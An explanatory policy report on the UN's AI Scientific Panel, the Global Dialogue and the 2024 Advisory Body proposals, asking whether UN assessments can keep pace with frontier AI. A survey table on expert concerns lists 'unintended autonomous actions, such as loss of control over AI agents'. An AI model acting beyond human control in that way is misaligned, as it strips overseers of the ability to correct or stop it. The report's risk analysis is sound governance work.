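# Can United Nations assessments of AI keep pace with frontier technology?

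## What does the United Nations do about AI, and what would keeping pace mean?

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is an organisation of 193 member states whose governments negotiate over matters that none of them can settle alone. Its agencies have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for years, largely by helping countries use it and prepare for it. In 2026 two new bodies began work on the technology itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, consists of 40 experts who review research on AI and report to governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss AI. It first met in July 2026, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the next meeting for May 2027 in New York.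 Both bodies originated in a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General.

Most of the worry about pace concerns a small class of systems called frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The class changes over time, so an assessment of frontier models covers whichever ones led the field at its cutoff date for evidence. Few organizations can afford the computing power to train one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models.

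Developers increasingly turn these models into AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a bug in a program will describe a fix, while an agent can open the code, make the fix, run the program and try again if the bug persists. Agents are harder to assess because the outcome depends on the tools they can use, the length of the task and any other agents working in the same environment.

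### What the UN's organs can and cannot do

The UN has no world legislature. Under the United Nations Charter, its founding treaty, every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss almost anything. The Assembly makes recommendations to governments, and United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) describes these as non-binding. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and sets up bodies to help with its work. A state two full years behind with its contributions ordinarily loses its vote.

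Members adopt most Assembly resolutions by consensus, after negotiating the text informally, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Consensus on AI has lately been harder to reach. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft, which leaves out military uses, in December. Adoption would show which governments support the text but would not oblige any of them to change a law.

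The Security Council is the UN organ whose decisions all members agree in the Charter to carry out. It can cut off a country's trade and communications, and it can authorise force. But it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any substantive decision also needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

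The two countries whose companies build nearly all the leading AI models both hold a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not bind either of them without its consent. When a veto blocks the Council, a 1950 resolution allows the General Assembly to take up a threat to the peace itself and propose collective measures, but these are only recommendations. The International Court of Justice also issues binding judgments, though only for the states that are parties to a case.

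The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's staff, whose members may not take instructions from any government. He can bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He can also gather experts and publish their advice, but he cannot make rules for states.

Specialised agencies such as the ITU are separate organisations with their own founding agreements. The UN proper coordinates them through agreements and recommendations but does not command them. Whether an agency's rules are binding depends on the agency. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, made up of the heads of the UN's organisations, compared several agencies' rules in its *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). States must comply with the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) unless they register disapproval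 or give notice of how their own practice differs. ITU standards are voluntary unless national law or the ITU's Radio Regulations make them compulsory.

### Assessing, discussing, agreeing rules, enforcing them

Complaints that the UN is too slow on AI tend to conflate several kinds of work. Experts can assess what the evidence shows, governments can discuss it and agree on rules, and somebody can enforce those rules. These activities require different powers, and the speed of one is a poor predictor of the speed of another.

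The Panel published its Preliminary Report in July 2026, within eleven months of its creation, by which time most similar bodies would have produced little. It does not make rules, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

The Assembly began discussing AI almost as fast. When its general debate closed in September 2026, its president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that more delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The committee vote two months later showed that little of this interest had turned into agreement, even on a non-binding text.

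Rules can come quickly when they are technical and voluntary. The ITU's fast-track procedure can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks, but the ITU has no comparable way to make a company follow one.

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, discussing aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, noted that adopting an international standard can take several years in some cases. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states against its standards but has no legal power to enforce them. National authorities do that, and the United States can refuse its airspace to a flight that does not comply without a UN vote. Nuclear safeguards have no similar way to avoid a UN vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states keep their non-proliferation promises, reports breaches to the Security Council, where permanent members can veto action.

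So a UN assessment of AI could be prompt and accurate but have no effect, and a government could act fast on evidence that no UN body has examined. Whether the assessments keep pace depends on the experts' work and its delivery. The other three activities are relevant as places where somebody might use the findings.

### Who else in the UN assesses AI

Several UN agencies were assessing AI before the Panel existed, but they mostly measure countries. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has a Readiness Assessment Methodology that accompanies its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and assesses how well prepared a country is to use and govern AI. UNESCO says member states asked for it to help them in "identifying their status at specific moments of their readiness trajectory". By 2024 it had reached over 50 countries. The report on Chile led to recommendations to update the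 laws on data protection and cybersecurity. India's report examined governance and infrastructure, among other things, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has a similar instrument, the AI Landscape Assessment. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments, completed between 2024 and 2026, and examines what readiness means in countries where people have already begun to adopt AI. Ten more assessments are under way. The ITU has a third framework, built from real AI projects. It covers infrastructure, skills, data, governance and innovation, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*. The frameworks appear to overlap considerably, although UNDP presents its assessment as a complement to UNESCO's.

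ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is closer to the Panel's remit. It tracks trends, and its themes include AI agents, effects on jobs and growth, coordination between governments, and technical standards. It also summarizes a July 2025 governance meeting in Geneva, and ITU offered that summary as possible input to the Dialogue. The report describes what governments and standards bodies were doing about AI that year.

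The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which began in 2020 as a temporary group, keeps UN agencies informed of one another's work. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists among the group's products a hub of more than 700 AI initiatives, in effect an inventory of the UN's own activity. It is now a standing group with over 50 member entities, and the ITU and UNESCO jointly run its secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*.

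A ministry could use all of this to plan its data laws or its schools, but not to find out whether the newest frontier model can help a novice attack a power grid. The Panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI's state, risks and capabilities, and the other agencies' output does not seem to contradict this.

### The evidence dilemma

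The Panel identified the central difficulty of its job, the evidence dilemma. A government that makes a major decision on AI early has little evidence to go on, while one that waits for firm evidence may miss its chance to act.

Part of the cause is how fast people adopt the technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A study that follows users for a year to see how their work or mental health changes cannot produce results until long after most of them have formed their habits. An aircraft, by contrast, may not fly until it has met safety criteria, and governments had several decades to agree on those criteria. AI models reach the market far more often than aircraft do, and governments still disagree on what would count as safe enough.

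Early evidence also tends to conflict. The Panel cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A labour minister reading both might fund retraining now and find in three years that the money was wasted, or wait and find that a cohort of young people never got a first job. More research would narrow the uncertainty but would take time.

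A scientific assessment cannot remove the dilemma and in one respect worsens it, because it adds delay. Appointed experts review what existing research shows, so they begin after other researchers have finished, and then need time to read, argue and draft. Waiting for findings to settle means governments get them late, but if the experts report unsettled findings, they will sometimes have to withdraw them. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and plans to issue thematic briefs, short reports on one pressing matter, between its annual reports. These should shorten the delay the experts add, but not the time the underlying research takes.

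### Three tests of keeping pace

Given the dilemma, no assessor can be fully up to date, and "keeping pace" needs a more modest meaning. Three tests give it one.

**Are the findings still true when they appear?** Publication lag is the time between an event or measurement and its appearance in an assessment. The Panel's chart of benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI ability) runs to the spring of 2026 and came out in July, so its newest figures were two or three months old. Whether that lag is short enough depends on the finding. The top score on a hard test may be beaten within a month, but the Panel also reported that AI development reflects only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, which will probably remain true for years. It therefore makes more sense to judge each finding separately than to call a whole report current or stale.

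**Do assessments reach governments before the decisions they concern?** The decision lag is the time between an assessment and a government decision that uses it. It depends as much on the diplomatic calendar as on the science. The Dialogue meets once a year, and the Assembly does most of its business between September and December. A finding published a week after a vote is too late to inform it. A finding published on time can also be old when governments use it. A government that relied on a score from April 2026 at the Dialogue of May 2027 would be using a thirteen-month-old measurement, even though the Panel had published it promptly.

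Developers know their own models far better than outsiders do. The Panel reported that developers largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results they choose to share. Some leading developers have also begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Governments would most want to know about these models, but independent researchers may have published little on them for a panel to review. A UN assessment could therefore be timely and accurate about every public model, yet miss a restricted one that should have determined how ministers voted.

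## What did the UN's Advisory Body recommend in 2024, and what came of it?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven proposals, including the Panel and the Dialogue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the 39-member body in October 2023 and gave it twelve months. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he recalled serious concerns at the time that a small group of countries and companies held power over AI.

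The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI came from 33 countries and from government, companies, universities and civil society, and they served in a personal capacity. The United Nations counts more than 2,000 nominations, while draft slides from the body give just over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries.

The group worked fast by UN standards, publishing an interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after its first meeting. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the report centred on seven functions that someone should perform internationally. These ranged from scanning the horizon for risks to holding states to agreed norms, which takes far more authority.

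The Advisory Body then spent most of 2024 collecting reactions. It held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and met governments, UN agencies and others more than 40 times. The final report came out in September 2024, the same month that member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital technology. A majority of the Advisory Body's members supported the report, and none had to endorse every point.

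### What experts feared in May 2024

As part of this work the Advisory Body commissioned a poll, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which 348 AI experts in 68 countries answered between 13 and 25 May 2024. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. They also rated 14 separate areas. These are the six that worried them most, and the two that worried them least:

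| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
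| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of control over AI agents | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The organisers drew the invitation list from contacts of the UN's technology envoy and the Advisory Body, including people who had attended the deep dives. They invited more experts during the fieldwork to improve the regional spread, and considered the final sample balanced. But the sample still consisted of people the UN already knew, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

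Respondents gave autonomous systems low scores, but they were judging an 18-month window that closed in November 2025, so a low score may have meant that they expected the harms later. Among those who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named agents as a trend that could have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk. Developers have since put much of their effort into agents. A research agenda based on the 2024 ranking would have left until last a subject that now needs a good deal of attention.

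The respondents disagreed less about the pace of change, with 74% expecting technical change to accelerate, 89% expecting adoption to accelerate, and none expecting adoption to slow down.

### Three gaps

The Advisory Body found that governments, companies and international organisations had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI. It argued that these left gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

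To assess representation, the Advisory Body counted which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the Council of Europe's treaty-drafting group, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. All 29 states in the UN's Western group were party to at least one, but 48 of 54 states in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean were party to none.

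This number is striking, but it partly reflects which initiatives were sampled. At most seven countries could have been party to all of them, because the sample included a G7 statement. It left out regional initiatives and UN texts that nearly every state had accepted, and the count gave countries no credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. The figure supports the Advisory Body's point that few states had a place in the groups where the early rules took shape, but it does not show that 118 countries had no AI policy or no say anywhere. It also dates from 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in July 2026 China launched an AI governance body in Shanghai with 29 founding nations, and a new count that included this body would be lower if any of the founders were among the 118.

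Coordination was failing both outside and inside the UN. Outside it, the countries taking part changed from one summit to the next. Brazil, China and Ireland backed the Bletchley declaration of November 2023 but were missing from the ministerial statement at Seoul the following May, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul text. Inside the UN, the Advisory Body listed 27 existing instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 further documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Each agency had written its own documents and dealt with its own ministries, so UNESCO talked to education ministers, the ITU talked to telecommunications ministers, and nobody covered the whole subject.

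The implementation gap covered two complaints, that nobody held governments and companies to their promises and that many countries lacked the means to use AI at all. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country, although the Advisory Body acknowledged that its list was only a proxy, since most of the machines on it lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

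### The seven recommendations

The first recommendation was a scientific panel to address a shortage of trustworthy information. Companies with large laboratories knew far more about AI than governments did, and so much was being published that officials struggled to tell findings from hype. The panel's 30 to 50 unpaid experts would publish a yearly report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also issue quarterly digests on uses of AI that could advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. Reports on newly emerging risks would have no fixed schedule, and the panel would decide when they were needed.

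The second recommendation was a policy dialogue, open to all states, to be held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. One meeting each year might focus on opportunities and the other on risks.

The third recommendation, a standards exchange, responded to a rapid increase in technical standards for AI. The main standards bodies had three in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, with no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". Businesses complained that the inconsistency raised their costs. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate the standards' quality and identify where new ones were needed, but it would not write standards itself.

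Three more proposals were about sharing the benefits of AI. One, a capacity development network, would link training centres, ideally one or two in each region, so that they could share teachers, data and computing time. A researcher in a country without a suitable computer could book time on one elsewhere to adapt an existing model to a local problem. Civil servants would learn how to govern AI, and promising people could take up fellowships in universities or companies.

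The global fund for AI would provide what such a network could not. Governments and companies would contribute money, computing time, models or data, and an independent board would distribute them. The Advisory Body wanted "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum for the countries with the least. It warned that the fund could not guarantee access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to get. Its examples included small and medium-sized models that could train farmers in their own language.

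The sixth recommendation was a framework for the data used to train models. In health care, about half of the leading data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law would start a process to agree on principles for training data, common standards for recording where data come from, and template contracts for sharing them. One proposed mechanism was the data trust, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms the owners set. The framework would create no new legal rights over data.

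The Advisory Body's last proposal was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, with some staff on loan from UN agencies. It would report to the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals, and work to stop agencies from duplicating one another's work. The Advisory Body also considered recommending a full international AI agency but decided against it for the time being.

### Objections in 2024

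Much of the criticism came in the consultations on the interim report, and the Advisory Body answered it in the final report. Some respondents wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body replied that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with such powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The last reason was probably decisive, and it concerns what governments would accept rather than how dangerous AI might become. The members also acknowledged in the report that, with systems this fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late.

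Others found the interim report vague and asked for action plans. The Advisory Body responded by listing first-year tasks for the AI office, including preparing the fund "with a view to funding initial projects within six months of establishment".

A third group of critics thought the interim report said too little about how companies obtain training data and keep their sources secret. They believed these practices threatened rights and concentrated economic power. The Advisory Body's response, the data framework, was mild. Its outcomes "need not be binding law", so a company that preferred secrecy could decline to use the model contracts.

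Some also doubted that support for inclusion would ever lead to action. The capacity network and the fund were meant to address this doubt, so the value of that response depends on whether they were set up.

### What had come of the proposals by late 2026

Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the network from the Advisory Body's recommendation through an initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya at the General Assembly. The network began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). That list does not include North America, which has much of the computing power. In *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact*, Snene (2026), an official responsible for the subject,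 called the network a starting point that must produce measurable projects and "not exist merely for the sake of networking".

The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which does some of what the Advisory Body wanted from an AI office but covers digital technology generally. UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) announced a laboratory, set up with Spanish support, to help countries make their AI rules compatible.

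The data framework is harder to find. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four initiatives that Guterres announced at the first Dialogue. They cover child safety, capacity building, the global fund and environmental transparency, but not training data. The writers work for an advocacy group that urged the Advisory Body to propose a scientific panel, so they have reason to present the Advisory Body's legacy generously. The table's information on attendance at the Dialogue comes from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

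| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Dates and money |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | At work, with 40 members | Created August 2025; first report July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Meets once a year instead of twice | First met 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE); next due May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | A theme of the ITU's yearly AI summit | On the ITU programme for 2026 |
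| Capacity development network | Launched | 5 July 2026; over 20 countries by mid-July (Caixin Global) |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal | $350 million to $1 billion a year (2024); $1–3 billion to start (2025); $3 billion (2026) |
| Data framework | Not among the four initiatives that Hickok and colleagues list | No sum proposed |
| AI office | ODET covers part of the role | Valencia laboratory opened May 2026 |

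Three of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations produced results within about a week of each other in July 2026, about 22 months after it reported: the Panel's first report, the Dialogue and the network. The body had said it was mindful of what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

### The fund that has not opened

The Advisory Body estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed, including donated computing time and other in-kind contributions. The upper figure was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The Advisory Body argued that no existing fund was suitable, and it examined the UN's Joint SDG Fund most closely. That fund received $57.7 million in 2023. Its stream for digital projects, which opened the same year, had funded only one project, worth $250,000.

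Governments adopted the Compact without creating the new fund. They instead asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and submit them to the General Assembly. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of his report as the completed milestone.

That report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier, where connections are unreliable, trained people are few and private investors see little return. It would pay for a national strategy and a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, and could close once it had met its goals. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up a tier in two to four years. Over that period, this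 comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, so the total, though larger, is not much of an increase on what the Advisory Body had suggested.

A summit on AI in Africa had already resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had launched a €200 billion investment programme. But several of the recent announcements did not identify a source for the money, and most existing funds served one country or region. The best argument for a global fund is that even if the African fund reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

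The weak point is funding. Guterres's report suggested that large technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. One inspiration was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but the AI contribution would be a donation, which any company could stop making. Experience with voluntary gifts is discouraging. Private donors gave the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 between 2017 and 2024. The report's other ideas included bonds that donor governments would repay over many years, and cancelling a poor country's debts if it spent the equivalent on AI, but each needs a government to commit money first.

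After submitting the report, Guterres told delegates that he would soon begin consulting member states and potential funders, according to a speech published by the United Nations. In February 2026 he called for a $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi, according to eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. Hickok and colleagues write that he "announced" the fund at the Dialogue in early July, but later that month, in Shanghai, he was still saying that the UN would soon propose one, according to Caixin Global. The Panel's Preliminary Report, also from July, called the fund a proposal. These accounts are compatible if he announced only an intention. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Hickok and colleagues count the fund among the business he leaves to his successor.

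### Would a faster UN have closed the gaps?

Most of the problems the Advisory Body identified would remain even if the UN could carry out any decision as soon as its members agreed on it.

Representation would improve most, since the UN can hand out seats, and it has largely done so already. If all 163 countries at the first Dialogue were UN members, at least 88 of the 118 excluded states attended. But 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, according to the United Nations financing report, and a delegation without specialists at home will struggle to question a technical finding, however promptly it receives it. Speed still has some bearing on representation. The Advisory Body noted that several of the existing groups were open to new members, but doubted that they would expand quickly enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

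Greater speed might make coordination worse. UN organisations have continued to found bodies with similar aims, and founding them sooner would not have reduced the overlap. United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network* describes a platform, separate from the capacity network, that also brings governments, universities and companies together on AI for development. IISD reported that the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission first met in the summer of 2026 and called for equitable access to AI. Two years after the Advisory Body reported, Guterres still described protections against AI risks as fragmented and governments as too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

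Some of the delay in setting up the fund was avoidable. The UN took nine months to produce the options that governments had asked for, and a year later it was still about to make a specific proposal. But all the options relied on voluntary contributions, and a faster procedure could not oblige donors to give.

Speed matters most for the panel and the dialogue, because a finding can lose its value before governments discuss it. The Advisory Body warned that its own survey of AI governance was "likely to be outdated within months". It proposed that the panel be able to report at any time and that governments meet about every six months. Member states agreed to one meeting a year, so the delay for a finding that just misses a session may be about twice as long as under the proposal.

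## How was the Scientific Panel set up, and what rules does it work under?

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. Diplomats took eleven months to agree on the Panel's terms, and choosing the members took another five and a half. The Panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026, just over 21 months after the promise, and the experts had only about four of those months to work.

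| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | – |
| First draft of the founding resolution | 19 March 2025 | 6 months |
| General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 5 months |
| Call for candidates opens | 25 September 2025 | 1 month |
| Call closes | 31 October 2025 | 5 weeks |
| General Assembly appoints the members | 12 February 2026 | 3½ months |
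| First meeting | 3 March 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| Preliminary Report | 1 July 2026 | 4 months |

Governments waited nearly six months for a draft, which is dated 19 March 2025, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Outside groups had first been able to comment in February, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy. Costa Rica and Spain jointly led four revisions between May and July. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, called the negotiations difficult, and much of the difficulty was over who would control the Panel. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

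Guterres convened the Advisory Body himself, but the Assembly had to approve the Panel's terms and, separately, its members. With that approval, the Panel became a standing body whose members the Assembly appoints, which makes its findings harder to dismiss as the Secretary-General's private advice.

The call for candidates drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each seat. The number of applications and the need to weigh expertise, region, gender and discipline together probably explain much of the wait between the closing date and the vote.

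Governments had already decided to hold the first Dialogue alongside the ITU's summer summit in Geneva, so the Panel's deadline was fixed. Time spent selecting members therefore reduced the time left for research. If selection had taken three months, the members would have had more than six months to write. The Panel had planned to present its first annual report at the Dialogue, but it produced a preliminary report instead and postponed the annual one until 2027. Delegations had five days to read the preliminary report before the Dialogue opened on 6 July.

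### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, but six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

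The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The Panel has no power to dictate anything, so the more plausible reading is that the US expects scientific findings to lead to rules and might prefer to prevent the findings. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on the Panel.

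Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which suggested a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against one alone. The United Nations account does not include reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's positions.

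### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly set out the Panel's founding rules in less than two pages of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and the current terms end on 11 February 2029. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list of candidates to the Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not serve.

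The long selection did at least improve representation. Guterres's list named 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members are from Africa, which the earlier AI initiatives had largely left out.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. At the first meeting they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

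The Panel must produce one summary report a year for the Dialogue, on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Thematic briefs are optional and have no deadline, so the Panel can use them to respond quickly to events but is not required to.

Because the Panel may not prescribe policy, it can estimate how many jobs a technology has displaced, for example, but cannot advise a government to tax that technology. Several delegations seem not to have understood this. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical recommendations. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

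The Panel and the Dialogue are limited to non-military AI. In June 2025, the second revised draft of the General Assembly resolution noted only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The fourth revision, on 17 July, applied the limit to the activities of both bodies, and this wording stayed in the final resolution. The exclusion leaves a large gap, since armed conflict ranked near the top of the concerns in the Advisory Body's poll. Global Partners Digital also feared that the limit would exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. The Panel has read the limit less strictly. Bengio told the Assembly that the report left out military applications but covered cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists can carry out as well as armies.

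When the Assembly reviews the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, it may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Panel members will then be about halfway through their terms, and governments may have seen only one full annual report.

### How far governments should steer

Tony Oweke described the arguments behind these rules in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so his account is first-hand but comes from one side.

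Developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the scientists. Both sides had reasonable fears, since scientists who answer to governments may soften unwelcome findings, but governments may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation. Developing countries had another reason to want a say, because they depend on AI systems they neither built nor control.

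Successive drafts changed who would choose the panel's members. The version of 15 May 2025 gave the choice to an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Member states would nominate ten committee members and elect them in a special plenary, and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. The next draft, three weeks later, replaced the committee with what Global Partners Digital called a more state-centric process. Under the final compromise, the Secretary-General proposes a list of members, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and the General Assembly makes the final decision.

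The committee might have protected the selection from diplomatic bargaining better than the final arrangement does. But it would have needed an election to fill half its seats before it could consider any candidates, and because the Geneva date was fixed, the Panel could easily have had no report to present.

Governments gave themselves no role in approving the Panel's reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed an advisory council of 40 states that would approve each report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The same majority could amend the wording. Governments do approve the summaries written by the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, which is one reason those assessments take years. An annual AI report could hardly be finished on time under a similar procedure. But because no government has endorsed the Panel's findings, any government can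 later reject them without contradicting itself.

### Members who work for technology companies

Negotiators found it much easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Industry pays for a great deal of AI research, and Oweke argues that this has tilted the field towards commercial applications and away from research on AI's effects on society. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, and he doubts that the Panel can fully protect its work from their employers. Some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

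The resolution allows no more than two panel members from the same employer, but it doesn't limit how many can come from the industry as a whole. Counting members' current jobs also misses some ties to industry. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, now directs a research laboratory but founded Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

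One argument for including company scientists on the Panel is that academics alone might misjudge what the newest systems can do. This argument is weaker if company scientists cannot share what they know, or are too familiar with the systems to judge them impartially.

The main safeguard is disclosure. The second revised draft of the resolution only encouraged candidates to declare their interests. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the third draft required them to do so. The final resolution also requires members to declare, for as long as they serve, any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality. It does not provide for anyone to check or publish the declarations, and it has no rule on when a member should step aside.

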